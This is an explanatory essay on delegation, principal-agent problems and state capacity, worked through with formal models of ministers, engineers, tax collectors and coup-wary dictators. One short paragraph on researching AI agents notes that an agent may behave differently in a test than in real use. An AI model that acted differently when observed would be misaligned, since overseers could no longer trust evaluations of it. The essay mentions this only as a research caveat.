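# Delegation in Bureaucracies and Armies: State Capacity, Principal-Agent Problems and the Case of AI Systems

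## What delegation and state capacity mean, and how they may be linked

Delegation means giving someone else the right to make a class of decisions. Every state does it, because no ruler can assess every field for tax or lead every platoon in person. State capacity is a state's ability to carry out its decisions, and it probably depends partly on how much rulers delegate, to whom and with what checks. Economists have mostly studied delegation, while political scientists and historians have mostly studied state capacity. Fewer people have studied the link between them.

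In *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama gives the interviewer Joseph Walker the example of an army ordered to take a village. A general sits at headquarters 100 kilometres back, and second lieutenants have to make the assault. The general has the right to decide, and he knows why the army wants the village. The lieutenants know which lane the defenders can fire down and whether the bridge still stands, but that information is out of date by the time a report reaches the general and his order comes back. If the general dictates the route, he has to choose it with incomplete information. Leaving the route to the lieutenants carries a different risk, because a lieutenant may report that the defence was too strong, and from 100 kilometres away the general cannot easily tell whether the attack failed or never really started.

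### Principals, agents and agency costs

Economists call the general the principal and the lieutenant the agent. In an early definition, Ross (1973) described the agent as acting for the principal "in a particular domain of decision problems", and his examples included the state and the governed. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) made delegation part of the definition, with the principal engaging the agent to perform a service and in doing so handing over some authority to decide.

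This would be harmless if both parties wanted the same thing, but usually they don't quite. The agent also has an advantage in information, which Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, divided into hidden action and hidden information. Under hidden action, the principal cannot see what the agent does, typically how hard he works. The principal sees the result, but can't work back from it to the effort because the result depends partly on luck. Under hidden information, the principal may see exactly what the agent does and still not know whether it was the right thing to do, because the agent knew something the principal didn't. The lieutenant who reports a strong defence may have both advantages.

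Principals and agents can spend resources on reducing the damage. Jensen and Meckling add up what this costs under three heads:

- monitoring costs, which the principal pays to limit the agent's departures from his interest;
- bonding costs, which the agent pays to reassure the principal, as when a tax collector deposits his own money as security;
- residual loss, the harm that remains after both have spent sensibly on the other two.

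Jensen and Meckling count budget limits and operating rules as monitoring. In work on government, the word more often means checking the agent's conduct, before he acts (prior approval) or afterwards (audit).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a province yields 100 in tax when a local collector uses everything he knows, and 70 when the ruler sets every assessment from the capital. If the ruler delegates, the collector pockets 10, auditing him costs 8 and arranging his security costs 2. These agency costs total 20, leaving the ruler with 80, which is still more than 70. If the ruler doubled spending on audits to 16 and this halved the theft to 5, agency costs would rise to 23. He is better off tolerating the larger theft, so some corruption doesn't prove that a ruler delegated badly.

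Jensen and Meckling remarked that the same problem exists in government bureaus and at every level of management, but they analyzed only the owners and top managers of companies. Extending the theory to states needs some care. Arrow pointed out that patients can hardly monitor their physicians, which would lead one to expect from the theory that physicians' fees depend on whether the patient recovers, yet they do not. He reasoned that contracts with many conditions are expensive to write and verify, that superiors judge people on criteria nobody could have stated in advance, and that much reward and punishment is social rather than monetary. These reasons seem to apply at least as well to officials and soldiers as to physicians.

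### Why the centre cannot simply collect the knowledge

A principal could escape these costs if he could collect what his agents know and decide everything himself. The best-known argument that he can't is Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which was written against central planning of the economy. Hayek granted that well-chosen experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but he pointed to another sort, knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which tramp steamers are sailing half empty. This knowledge can't reach the centre as statistics, because whoever compiles them lumps together things that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. The planner therefore has to find a way to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

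People who apply Hayek's argument to hierarchies tend to leave out two of its qualifications. Hayek thought that the man on the spot also needs to know how his decision fits into the wider picture. In a market, he learns this from prices. An army or a tax office has no prices for most of what it does, so he has to learn it from orders that explain their purpose and from reports by neighbouring units. Hayek also thought the problem arises from change. If circumstances stayed as the planners expected, a detailed plan drawn up once would work well enough, so the case for delegating should be stronger in a battle than in issuing passports. Fukuyama told Walker that, according to Hayek's essay, 99 per cent of useful information in an economy is local, but the essay gives no such figure, and the proportion surely varies with the task.

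Arrow gives the example of a planned economy in which factories know their own productive potential and the planning office doesn't. Managers have a reason to hide spare capacity, since admitting to it will get their factory a harder target. Some knowledge therefore stays at the bottom of a hierarchy because the people who have it would rather not share it, and some because it can't be conveyed in a report. An agent's private knowledge is a reason to delegate to him, but it also makes it easier for him to serve his own interests.

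### Weber's two types of administration

Rulers have dealt with this in different ways, two of which the sociologist Max Weber described in *Bureaucracy* (1921). Under patrimonial administration, a ruler acts through people he personally trusts, such as companions, court servants and trustees. He gives them tasks as the need arises, without precise limits, and settles matters by granting favours and privileges. Under bureaucratic administration, each office has a fixed area of responsibility within a hierarchy. Officials have expert training, work full time, keep written files, apply general rules and keep the office's money apart from their own. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021) points out that officials who may not live off the office need a salary and a pension. Weber considered permanent offices with fixed areas of responsibility the historical exception, even among large states.

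Weber's patrimonial and bureaucratic types can be read as addressing different parts of the agency problem, though he did not put it that way. The patrimonial ruler picks people who share his goals or depend on him, and accepts that they may not be very good at the job, while the bureaucratic ruler picks people who can do the job and relies on rules and files to keep them honest. Both are ideal types, and real administrations mix them.

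Weber's official has less freedom than the word "expert" might suggest. Fukuyama (2013), in *What Is Governance?*, complains that Weber's requirement of strict discipline turns officials into robots who exist to do the principal's bidding. This may be a little unfair to Weber, who also wrote that a higher office may not simply take over the business of a lower one where jurisdictions are clear. His official has a protected sphere of decision, but no say over goals.

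### State capacity, and an objection to the term

Most definitions of state capacity resemble that of the sociologist Michael Mann, who in 1984 wrote of a state's capacity to penetrate civil society and implement political decisions throughout its territory. Scholars usually divide it into fiscal capacity (raising revenue), coercive capacity (keeping order and fighting wars) and administrative capacity (running offices that keep records, enforce rules and provide services). The most common measure, tax revenue as a share of national income, is a rough one. Fukuyama points out that the United States collected far more during the two world wars than in peacetime, so its peacetime taxation reflects what voters want as well as what the state could collect.

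Williams (2020), in *Beyond State Capacity*, makes the more basic objection that nearly all definitions treat capacity as potential, meaning what a bureaucracy could do if asked, whereas performance is what it did. The two match only if the bureaucracy acts like a single agent carrying out clear orders as well as it can, but real bureaucracies have many agents and several principals at once. If a permit needs correct work from five officials in turn, and each gets it right 90 per cent of the time, about 59 per cent of permits come out right (0.9^5). Training one of the five to perfection raises that only to about 66 per cent. The principals, such as legislators, ministers, auditors and interest groups, go on fighting over a policy long after its official adoption and pull the agency in different directions.

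Williams's example is the failed launch of healthcare.gov, the American government's health insurance website. The federal government counts as high-capacity on any measure, the site was a top political priority, and the government employed plenty of people with the right skills. But they were in the wrong places, authority was fragmented, and employees seem to have concealed critical information from one another. Conversely, researchers keep finding "islands of excellence" inside weak states.

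Williams wants to keep the concept, which he thinks suits broad historical comparison. But his distinction matters for delegation because changing who decides does not change the staff, budget or buildings. Any benefit must come from turning more of the existing potential into performance. The claim that delegation raises capacity therefore stays vague until someone names a task and a result to measure, such as tax collected or the price an office paid for paper.

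### Fukuyama's hypothesis

Fukuyama's paper proposes a specific link between delegation and state capacity. He defines an agency's autonomy by the number and nature of the mandates its political principals issue. An agency has more autonomy when its mandates are fewer and more general. In his example, an agency receives a broad mandate to procure an advanced strike fighter. It loses some discretion with each further instruction, such as to use contractors in certain congressional districts, give work to minority-owned firms, or reach a level of performance that a rival service wants.

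Write a for autonomy, c for the capacity of the officials and Q(a, c) for the quality of government that results. Fukuyama drew curves instead of writing functions, but his hypothesis comes to two claims:

1. For any fixed c, Q rises with a up to some best level m(c), and falls beyond it.
2. m(c) rises with c.

Agencies with too little autonomy become slow and rule-bound, or fill up with political appointees. Agencies with too much start setting their own goals, as Fukuyama thinks the armed services of imperial Germany and Japan did when they took over foreign policy before the world wars. The best level of autonomy is lower where officials are poorly trained or corrupt, and higher where they are professionals. That would explain why development agencies advise poor countries to limit their officials' discretion, while reformers in rich countries want to give officials more.

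In the interview with Walker, he briefly argued that the government can safely delegate a lot to the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, because economists with doctorates staff it. By contrast, he said, the Transportation Security Administration, which screens airline passengers, employs many people whose education ended with high school and gives them simple rules to follow. This comparison is weak evidence because the two agencies also have very different tasks. Screening repeats the same operation millions of times and is easier to govern by rules than monetary policy. Governments also have a separate reason to keep a central bank independent, since they may be tempted to loosen monetary policy before an election.

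Fukuyama's concept of capacity also conflates competence, which is how accurately an agent can do what he intends, with bias, which is the gap between what the agent wants and what the principal wants. Fukuyama measures capacity by resources and professionalisation, and he values professional training partly because he expects its norms to guide officials when nobody is watching. The German and Japanese officers were highly competent, but by Fukuyama's own account the problem was what they did with their freedom, so competence alone can't make autonomy safe.

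Fukuyama's paper does not test the hypothesis. He places countries on his diagram by judgement, concluding that China and Nigeria should reduce autonomy, the United States should increase it, and India probably needs to do both, depending on the agency. Without independent measurements, almost any result could fit the hypothesis. If an agency improves after gaining discretion, it was below its best level of autonomy, and if it gets worse, it was above. To test the hypothesis, a researcher has to measure officials' capacity beforehand, using something other than performance, and then compare agencies. At some point between the best level for weak officials and the best level for strong ones, the same extra discretion should harm the weak agency and help the strong one. Researchers have since attempted similar tests using procurement data and surveys of officials.

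### Which way the link runs

Walker asked Fukuyama whether bureaucracies that delegate better go with higher state capacity. Fukuyama said yes, but he explained that the capacity of the people receiving authority determines how much to delegate, which answers a slightly different question. A few minutes earlier he had argued in the other direction, saying that the way to make the American bureaucracy more efficient is to delegate more authority to it. He had also credited the US Army's recovery after Vietnam partly to mission command, under which superiors state the aim and subordinates choose the means.

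Delegation and state capacity may be linked in two ways. Delegation may raise capacity, because officials with room to decide can use what they know, try things and learn by doing. Capacity may also make delegation possible, because a state can trust its officials with decisions once it has competent and honest ones. Both could be true and reinforce each other. Both also predict that capable states delegate more, so a correlation across countries cannot distinguish between them. But they lead to different advice for a weak state. If delegation raises capacity, the state should delegate now. If capacity has to come first, it should write tighter rules and spend its money on recruitment and training.

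The evidence on the link between delegation and state capacity is uneven. Formal models show what follows from assumptions about bias, competence and information, including whether greater competence leads to more delegation, but they cannot show that the assumptions hold in practice. Case studies of armies and tax administrations can show the order of events, such as whether officials were trained before they were trusted to make decisions. However, the cases are a skewed sample, because historians write more about spectacular victories and collapses than about ordinary years. Historical personnel records cover thousands of officials. Where a change in appointment rules affected only some posts, researchers can compare those posts with the rest and get close to a fair comparison, though only for outcomes that were recorded.

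Field experiments test most directly whether changing officials' discretion or pay changes results. They usually alter one thing in one service for a year or two. Williams notes that nearly all of them study a single principal with a single agent, or with several agents who don't interact, which leaves out much of what makes bureaucracies difficult. Procurement data let researchers compare many offices buying the same goods. Surveys record how much freedom officials say they have, which may differ from the freedom the rules give them.

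An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps. Researchers can delegate the same task to an AI agent hundreds of times and change only the instructions, which they can't do with a tax collector. But the researchers choose the tasks, and an agent may behave differently in a test than at work. Incident reports come from real use, but they cover only what someone noticed and decided to disclose.

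## Formal models of delegating to someone who knows more

A minister has to decide how much to spend on flood defences in a distant district. The right amount, x, lies between 0 and 1 (in millions), and she considers every value in that range equally likely. If she spends y, her loss is the squared error (y − x)², so an error of 0.2 gives her four times the loss of an error of 0.1. A district engineer knows x exactly, but he likes large embankments and would always rather spend x + b, where b is his bias. She cannot pay him to be honest.

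Ball and Gao (2023) point out in *Benefiting from Bias* that much of the formal literature on delegation assumes this combination of a uniform range, squared losses and a constant bias. The arithmetic is easy enough to do by hand.

If the minister decides alone, her best choice is the midpoint, 0.5. Her expected loss is the variance of a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. If she hands the decision to the engineer, he spends x + b and is off by b every time, so she loses b². With b = 0.1, that is 0.010, about an eighth of her expected loss from deciding alone. Full delegation is better for her than deciding alone if b² is below 1/12, or b is below about 0.29.

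### Asking for advice instead

The minister could also keep the decision and ask the engineer what x is. If she believed him, he would report x + 0.1. She knows that, so she would subtract 0.1 from his report, and he would then add more. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed this problem for an adviser who faces no penalty for lying and whose claims can't be verified. In equilibrium, the adviser reveals only which of several intervals x lies in.

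Suppose there are two intervals, "low" and "high", with the cut at a. On hearing "low" the minister spends the middle of the lower interval, a/2, and on hearing "high" she spends (1 + a)/2. When x is exactly a, the engineer must be indifferent between the two reports, or he would shift the cut. The amount he wants there, a + b, therefore has to lie halfway between the two amounts she might spend:

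a + b = ½ [a/2 + (1 + a)/2], which gives a = ½ − 2b.

With b = 0.1 the cut is at 0.3, and she spends either 0.15 or 0.65, each 0.25 away from the 0.4 that the engineer wants at the cut. An interval of length L adds L³/12 to her expected loss (its probability, L, times the variance within it, L²/12), so her expected loss with advice is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. Three intervals are impossible because each has to be 4b = 0.4 longer than the one below it, and three such intervals don't fit between 0 and 1. The upper interval is longer because that is where the engineer has a motive to exaggerate. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof and repaired it, so the theorem still holds.

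Advice is therefore much better than guessing, but the loss from it is about three times the loss from letting the engineer decide. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that this ranking holds quite generally: a principal prefers delegating to a better-informed agent over communicating with him, unless their conflict is large relative to her uncertainty. Foerster and Habermacher, in a later paper, describe the choice as one between losing control and losing information. The flood example shows why losing control is usually less harmful. The loss under two-interval advice is b² + 1/48, which is always worse than the b² lost under delegation. Advice also stops carrying any information once b reaches 0.25, when full delegation is still better than guessing. For small biases the loss from advice is roughly b/3, so halving the bias only halves that loss, while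 it cuts the loss from delegation to a quarter.

Dessein also found that a principal who delegates but keeps a veto is usually worse off than one who delegates fully, unless their conflict of interest with the agent is extreme. Sometimes the principal does best by delegating to an intermediary.

The ranking depends on the engineer knowing x precisely. *Informational control and organizational design* shows that it reverses when the principal can restrict how much the expert learns, as long as their preferences aren't too far apart. Suppose the minister lets the engineer learn only which quarter of the range x lies in. If it is the lowest quarter, his best estimate of x is 0.125, so he wants 0.225. An honest report gets him 0.125, which is 0.1 too little, and reporting the next quarter gets him 0.375, which is 0.15 too much. So he tells the truth, and she loses only 1/192, or about 0.005.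 There are probably few real administrations where a superior could control an expert's knowledge this finely.

### Limits on discretion

A principal can also delegate partially, by letting the agent choose freely within limits. In 1977, Bengt Holmström introduced the problem of which limits to set. In the flood example, the solution is a spending ceiling.

To find the best ceiling C, consider when it binds. The engineer wants x + b, so he runs into the ceiling whenever x is above C − b. The ceiling is right if C is what the minister herself would choose, knowing only that he has hit it, and that is the average of x between C − b and 1:

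C = (C − b + 1)/2, which gives C = 1 − b.

With b = 0.1 the ceiling is 0.9. When x is below 0.8, the engineer still overspends by 0.1, so the minister's loss is 0.010. When x is between 0.8 and 1, he spends 0.9, which is sometimes too much and sometimes too little, and the average squared error is 0.2²/12, or about 0.0033. Her expected loss is therefore 0.8 × 0.010 + 0.2 × 0.0033, or about 0.0087. In general, her expected loss is b² − (4/3)b³. The ceiling constrains the engineer only at the top of the range, where his bias would lead him to spend amounts the minister knows are too high. She doesn't need a floor, because he never wants to spend too little.

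| Bias b | Guess alone | Ask for advice | Delegate fully | Delegate with ceiling 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

The ceiling hardly matters for a nearly loyal engineer. At b = 0.3, handing over the decision without limits is worse than guessing, but a ceiling of 0.7 makes it a good deal better than guessing. Delegating keeps some value until b reaches 0.5, when the ceiling falls to 0.5, the amount she would have chosen anyway.

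Theorists differ slightly on what Holmström proved. Ball and Gao credit him with showing that an interval of permitted decisions is optimal in the uniform case, whereas Alonso and Matouschek write in *Relational Delegation* (2004) that he considered only intervals from the start and did not characterise the optimum. In *Optimal delegation* (2008), they gave general conditions under which an interval is optimal, and found that these hold when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. This may explain why simple limits are so common, such as a rule that lets managers approve projects up to a certain size.

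All of this assumes that the minister keeps her word. If the engineer spends 0.5, the minister can work out that x is 0.4, and she would like to overrule him. If he expects her to do that, his choice becomes only advice, and the loss goes back up from 0.0087 to 0.031. Alonso and Matouschek studied a principal who can always overrule but who deals with a long series of agents. If she cares enough about the future, she leaves their decisions alone, because agents who stop trusting her will stop revealing what they know. A very impatient principal can't credibly promise to do this.

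### The ally principle

Since the best ceiling is 1 − b, the minister should give more room to an engineer whose aims are closer to hers. Political scientists call this the ally principle. In the table, the loss from delegating rises with bias in both columns, so if all the available engineers knew x, she would also choose the least biased one.

Gailmard (2001), in *Expertise, Subversion, and Bureaucratic Discretion*, reached the same conclusion indirectly. A legislature that disagrees with an agency has more reason to study the policy for itself, and once it knows more, it has less to gain from delegating.

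The principle can fail when the agent has to work for his information. Ball and Gao let the agent choose how much effort to put into learning x, which may fail. An unbiased engineer who has learned nothing would spend 0.5, which is also the minister's best guess. To make him study the river properly, she has to make ignorance worse for him by forbidding amounts around 0.5, but this also hurts her whenever his study fails. An engineer with a bias of 0.1 who has learned nothing would spend 0.6. She can forbid amounts around 0.6 and still allow him something close to 0.5, so the ban hurts her less. Ball and Gao prove that, for a range of effort costs, the principal prefers an agent with a small bias to one with none. The result holds only for small biases and requires that the principal can commit to banning options she may later want, so it is probably better treated as an exception than as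 advice on whom to hire.

### Adding competence

Now suppose the engineer still aims at x + b but makes errors that average zero and have variance s². The minister's expected loss from full delegation becomes b² + s². With b = 0.1 and s = 0.3, that is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, more than the 0.083 she expects to lose by guessing. She should keep the decision, even though she knows nothing about the river and he knows something. With the same bias, full delegation is better than guessing only if s is below about 0.27.

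Bias and error of the same size add equally to the minister's loss. A trusted companion with no bias and an error of s = 0.2 causes a loss of 0.04, and so does an expert who makes no errors but has a bias of b = 0.2.

The calculation reproduces half of Fukuyama's hypothesis: the best level of autonomy rises with the officials' capacity, though in a single jump at s = 0.27 instead of gradually. The other half, the fall in quality beyond the best level, comes from bias. With b = 0.1 and no errors, the minister's loss is 0.046 with a ceiling of 0.5, 0.0087 with a ceiling of 0.9, and 0.010 with no ceiling. With b = 0 and no errors, raising the ceiling never increases the loss.

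Even the part of the result that holds depends on where the errors come from. If the engineer misjudges how much to spend, the minister can avoid his errors by deciding for herself. But if he builds badly whatever the budget, she loses s² whether or not she delegates. She is then comparing 1/12 + s² with b² + s², so his competence doesn't affect her decision. Several of the standard results fail in models of weak administrations, which build on this point.

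The minister may also not know s. *Optimal Sequential Delegation* (Kováč and Krähmer, 2013) considers an agent who privately knows how good he is at interpreting the information he will get. The principal can offer him a menu of ranges of discretion and let him pick one before he gets that information. Under some conditions, this is strictly better for the principal than imposing a single range on every agent.

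### Formal and real authority

Most officials don't start out knowing the right answer, and how hard they look for it depends on whether anyone will act on what they find. Aghion and Tirole (1997) model this in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguishing formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision).

A principal and an agent can choose among several projects that all look the same until someone investigates. At least one would be a disaster, so a person who has learned nothing won't pick at random. The principal's favourite project is worth B to her and the agent's favourite is worth v to him. (Aghion and Tirole write b instead of v, but b already stands for bias here.) If the agent's favourite goes ahead, the principal gets αB on average, and if hers goes ahead, he gets βv on average. The parameters α and β lie between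 0 and 1 and measure how well the principal's and agent's interests agree. Each can work to learn all the payoffs. The principal succeeds with probability E, and her effort lowers her payoff by g_P(E). The agent succeeds with probability e, and his effort lowers his payoff by g_A(e).

Suppose the principal keeps formal authority. When she is informed she picks her own favourite. When she isn't and the agent is, she approves his proposal, because αB is better than nothing. Their expected payoffs are:

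- principal: E·B + (1 − E)·e·αB − g_P(E)
- agent: E·βv + (1 − E)·e·v − g_A(e)

Each works up to the point where a little more effort costs as much as it brings in:

- principal: g_P′(E) = (1 − αe)B
- agent: g_A′(e) = (1 − E)v

The model depends mainly on how the agent decides how much research to do. His research is useful to him only when the principal hasn't done her own, so he does less when she does more.

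If she delegates formal authority, the agent picks his favourite whenever he is informed, and otherwise takes her suggestion if she has one:

- principal: e·αB + (1 − e)·E·B − g_P(E), so that g_P′(E) = (1 − e)B
- agent: e·v + (1 − e)·E·βv − g_A(e), so that g_A′(e) = (1 − βE)v

Once the principal has delegated the decision, she can't overrule the agent, so he loses less when she is informed, and he works harder. She works less and has to accept his preferred option whenever he is informed.

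Whether the gain in initiative outweighs the loss of control depends on how well the principal's and agent's interests agree. Suppose B and v are both 1 and the effort costs are E² and e². If interests agree well (α = β = 0.8), keeping authority gives E = 0.375 and e = 0.3125, and the principal's payoff is 0.391. Delegating swaps the two effort levels and raises her payoff to 0.398. If interests agree less (α = β = 0.5), she gets 0.327 by keeping authority and 0.296 by delegating. The ally principle holds here too, but for a different reason than in the flood example. The agent's extra initiative helps the principal only if he uses it on projects she likes.

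#### Overload

A principal can also lose control without delegating anything. If she has m subordinates with similar tasks, and her cost depends on the total attention she gives them, her condition becomes g_P′(mE) = (1 − αe)B, while each subordinate's stays the same. With the numbers above and α = 0.8, a principal with one subordinate is informed about 38 per cent of matters. With four, she is informed about 8 per cent of the matters each of them handles. Each subordinate is then less worried about being overruled, so he informs himself about 46 per cent of his matters, up from 31. She now accepts his proposals in 42 per cent of cases, up from 20, although she still has the right to decide every case.

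Aghion and Tirole show that the best number of subordinates always overloads the principal, in the sense that one more would lose her money if the others' effort stayed the same. She hires that many because being overworked makes her promise not to interfere believable. A promise to take afternoons off would not be believable, since she could always come back to the office.

Urgency has a similar effect. If a late decision would be worth little, the principal checks the agent's proposal quickly or not at all, then approves it. An organisation chart or a statute listing who must approve what can therefore be a poor guide to how much a state actually delegates.

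#### When checking helps and when it hurts

Aghion and Tirole reconcile the claim that supervision discourages effort with the ordinary case for audits. In a standard model of auditing, everyone knows beforehand what misconduct looks like, such as embezzling funds or cheating on taxes, and checking makes the culprit more likely to be caught. More checking then improves behaviour, provided the auditors, who are agents too, do their job. In Aghion and Tirole's model, nobody knows the right project until someone has studied the options, and checking means redoing the agent's work and possibly overruling him. A tax office probably needs both models, one for the collector's honesty with the money and the other for his judgement about which villages can pay.

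They also describe an intermediate arrangement called contingent delegation. The agent goes ahead without prior approval, and the principal may stop him later. She loses something by stopping a project that has begun, so she does it only when a lot is at stake. This preserves more of the agent's initiative than prior approval would, and more of her control than full delegation would.

Keeping authority may also deprive her of information that the agent already has. Suppose he knows something that would make her investigation easier. As a subordinate, he gains from telling her only if β is greater than e, that is, if he would do better under an informed superior than by relying on his own chance of finding a good project and getting it approved. When their interests differ a lot, he keeps quiet. He resembles the factory managers in Arrow's example who hid their spare capacity from the planners,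 except that he fears being overruled.

Several of these results assume that an uninformed principal would rather approve the agent's preferred option than do nothing. If that option might seriously harm her, she has to demand evidence before approving it, and the agent has less real authority than the formulas imply. The results also assume at first that the agent doesn't respond to money.

### Why officials acquire expertise

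Aghion and Tirole note that an agent who values control over a decision will work for a lower wage if he gets it, so a principal can delegate instead of paying more. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, used this idea to explain how a civil service comes to have experts.

In their model, officials are either zealots, who care about policy but prefer a different policy from the legislature's, or slackers, who care only about money. The legislature can't tell which type an official is. An official may spend his first period in office learning his field, but most of what he learns is worth little to other employers. A former official can earn more elsewhere than the government pays. The legislature sets how far each official may move policy from its default, but it can't pay him for learning or punish him for how policies turn out.

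A slacker's choice is simple. Learning costs effort and brings him no money, so he doesn't learn, and after one period he leaves for the better wage. A zealot learns if

g + p(h − d) > k,

where k is the cost of learning and g is what being informed is worth to him in the first period. The probability that he can keep his post if he wants it is p. If he stays, h is what he gains from making policy himself with more discretion, compared with leaving it to an unknown successor, and d is the pay he gives up.

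With the invented values g = 3, h = 9, d = 4 and k = 5, the left side is 7.5 when tenure is secure (p = 0.9), and the zealot learns. Under a patronage system that replaces most officials after each election (p = 0.2), it is 4, and he doesn't. If tenure is secure but experienced officials get no more discretion than new ones, h falls to 2 and the left side to 1.2, so again he doesn't learn. In this example, he learns only if he is likely to keep his job and can expect more discretion with experience.

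The legislature can't bind itself to grant that discretion later, but it doesn't have to, because giving an expert discretion will be in its own interest. Any official still there in the second period must be a zealot who has learned his field, since everyone else has left. The legislature gives no discretion to an official it knows has learned nothing, because it can guess as well as he can.

In this model, only officials with a stake in the policy find it worthwhile to become experts, so secure tenure does not produce the neutral experts reformers had hoped for, who would carry out whatever policy they were given. The legislature must choose between competent officials with their own agenda and officials who lack expertise. It creates its own agency problem by choosing the experts, but this may still be its best available option.

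Gailmard and Patty list conditions under which the arrangement breaks down and nobody acquires expertise. Tenure may be too insecure, the gap in pay too wide, or learning too hard. Officials' aims may also be so far from the legislature's that it won't grant them any discretion. Less obviously, there may be too many zealots. An official who cares about policy keeps caring after he leaves, so if his successor is almost certain to be a zealot too, he can take the better-paid job and let the successor do the learning. The result also disappears where policy involves little uncertainty, because then nobody needs an expert.

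Higher government pay helps keep experts as long as it stays below the outside wage. Above that level, slackers stay too, and the legislature can no longer infer that an experienced official is competent. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) added promotion standards to the model, along with politicians who can't credibly promise not to meddle. They found that the right personnel rules depend on whether an agency's expertise has a market outside government.

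In the flood example, the minister delegated to an engineer who was already good enough. Here the prospect of discretion leads the official to become competent. In these models, then, state capacity can lead to delegation, and delegation can also build state capacity.

### Paying for what can be measured

Gailmard and Patty rule out payment for results, though a state might avoid much of the trouble by measuring what officials achieve and paying them for it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, such payment increases delegation in practice. An agent who shares in the profit works harder to find good projects, and the principal, who keeps less of the profit, has less reason to investigate for herself. Aghion and Tirole cite General Electric in the 1980s, where headquarters left the mature businesses alone and ran them through budgets and bonuses, but took a close interest in aircraft engines and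 medical equipment, where good targets were harder to write down.

In a 1991 paper, Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the standard account of what goes wrong when an agent has several tasks and is rewarded only for those that are easy to measure. Suppose a tax collector is willing to work ten hours a day without any special reward, and doesn't mind how he divides them. He can collect money, which the treasury counts, or keep the land register accurate, which it can't easily check. The treasury needs both, since next year's assessments depend on the register. For simplicity, suppose the value of his day is the hours he spends on one task multiplied by the hours he spends on the other. On a fixed salary he is content to divide his time as instructed, and five hours on each are worth 25. If the treasury then offers him a small commission on the money he collects, he spends all ten hours collecting,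 because work on the register pays nothing extra. The value of his day falls to 10 × 0 = 0.

The treasury could raise the commission to make the collector work eleven or twelve hours, but he would spend the extra hours collecting too. The treasury does better to pay him a flat salary, even though it can measure collections perfectly. Holmström and Milgrom argue that so many jobs have weak incentives because strong incentives for one task draw effort away from the others.

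The two most important assumptions are that the tasks compete for the same time or attention and that the agent will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. If the collector would do nothing on a salary, the treasury may still be better off paying a commission, even if it ruins the register. If accurate records made collecting easier this year, the commission would encourage both tasks. The treasury can also pay one person a commission to collect and another a salary to keep the register, provided that the collector can't influence what the registrar writes down.

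The model also gives the treasury a reason to limit the collector's discretion. If it can't reward work on the register, it can still make the alternatives less attractive, for example by forbidding him to trade on his own account or do paid work for landowners. Holmström and Milgrom argue that employers should rely on such restrictions most where performance is hard to measure. By this reasoning, government offices may have so many rules partly because so little of their work can be measured. A reformer who relaxes the rules without finding a better measure should expect officials to spend some of their new freedom on other things.

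## Formal models of rulers with disloyal or weak administrations

The minister in the flood example could lose only money through a bad engineer, but many rulers have also had to worry about losing their positions or their lives. A ruler whose generals might overthrow him may prefer them to be mediocre. If a ruler's officials can't carry out instructions, he may not try to make them more capable, because he would gain too little from it.

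### The dictator and the vizier

In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled a dictator choosing a vizier, or close subordinate. A competent vizier is more useful, but he is also better at judging which plots against the dictator would succeed, so he knows when to change sides.

Suppose plotters ask a general for help. With probability 0.25 the plot is strong and would succeed with probability 0.8 if he joined. Otherwise it is weak and would succeed with probability 0.1. Staying loyal is worth 1 to him, a successful coup is worth 2, and a failed coup is worth 0 because the ruler executes him. He therefore joins if he thinks the chance of success is above 0.5. A mediocre general can't tell a strong plot from a weak one, so he estimates the chance of success at 0.275 (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1) and stays loyal. A competent general can tell them apart.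 He joins when the plot is strong, and so overthrows the ruler with probability 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2.

Now let a war break out with probability p. The competent general would lose it with probability 0.2 and the mediocre one with probability 0.5. Either a coup or a lost war removes the ruler, and he cares only about staying in power. If the two risks are independent, his chances of survival are:

- with the mediocre general: 1 − 0.5p
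- with the competent general: 0.8 × (1 − 0.2p) = 0.8 − 0.16p

These are equal when 0.34p = 0.2, so the ruler prefers the mediocre general when the chance of war is below about 0.59. If r is the chance of a successful coup by the competent general, the threshold is r/(0.3 + 0.2r). It falls to 0.31 when r is 0.1, and once r exceeds 0.375 the ruler prefers the mediocre general even if war is certain. This fits Egorov and Sonin's conclusion that weak and vulnerable dictators are the most likely to sacrifice competence.

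Appointing the mediocre general can benefit the ruler while harming the country. If the chance of war is 50 per cent, it reduces the ruler's risk of losing power from 28 to 25 per cent but raises the country's risk of losing a war from 10 to 25 per cent.

How far this applies to real rulers depends on what they want and what a defeat would do to them. If only half of lost wars bring the ruler down, he never chooses the competent general, however likely war is. If he minds a defeat for its own sake as much as he minds losing power, the chance of war above which he chooses the competent general drops from 0.59 to 0.31. A longer time horizon makes no difference by itself, because if the risks are the same every year, the same general is always the safer choice. It does matter if the benefits come late. A competent general may need five years to train an army but could stage a coup in the first,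 so a ruler who doubts that he will last five years has little reason to appoint him.

The calculation also treats the general's loyalty as fixed, but the ruler can influence it. Raising the value of staying loyal from 1 to just over 1.6 would keep the competent general out of even a strong plot, so a rich ruler might be able to afford a competent general. He could also divide the army between rival commanders, a common form of coup-proofing. A visibly weak army might also invite the war that the ruler is betting will not happen. *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), a later Moscow Times column by one of the two authors, calls their version a "toy model", good for a rough idea but often impractical for precise estimates or forecasts.

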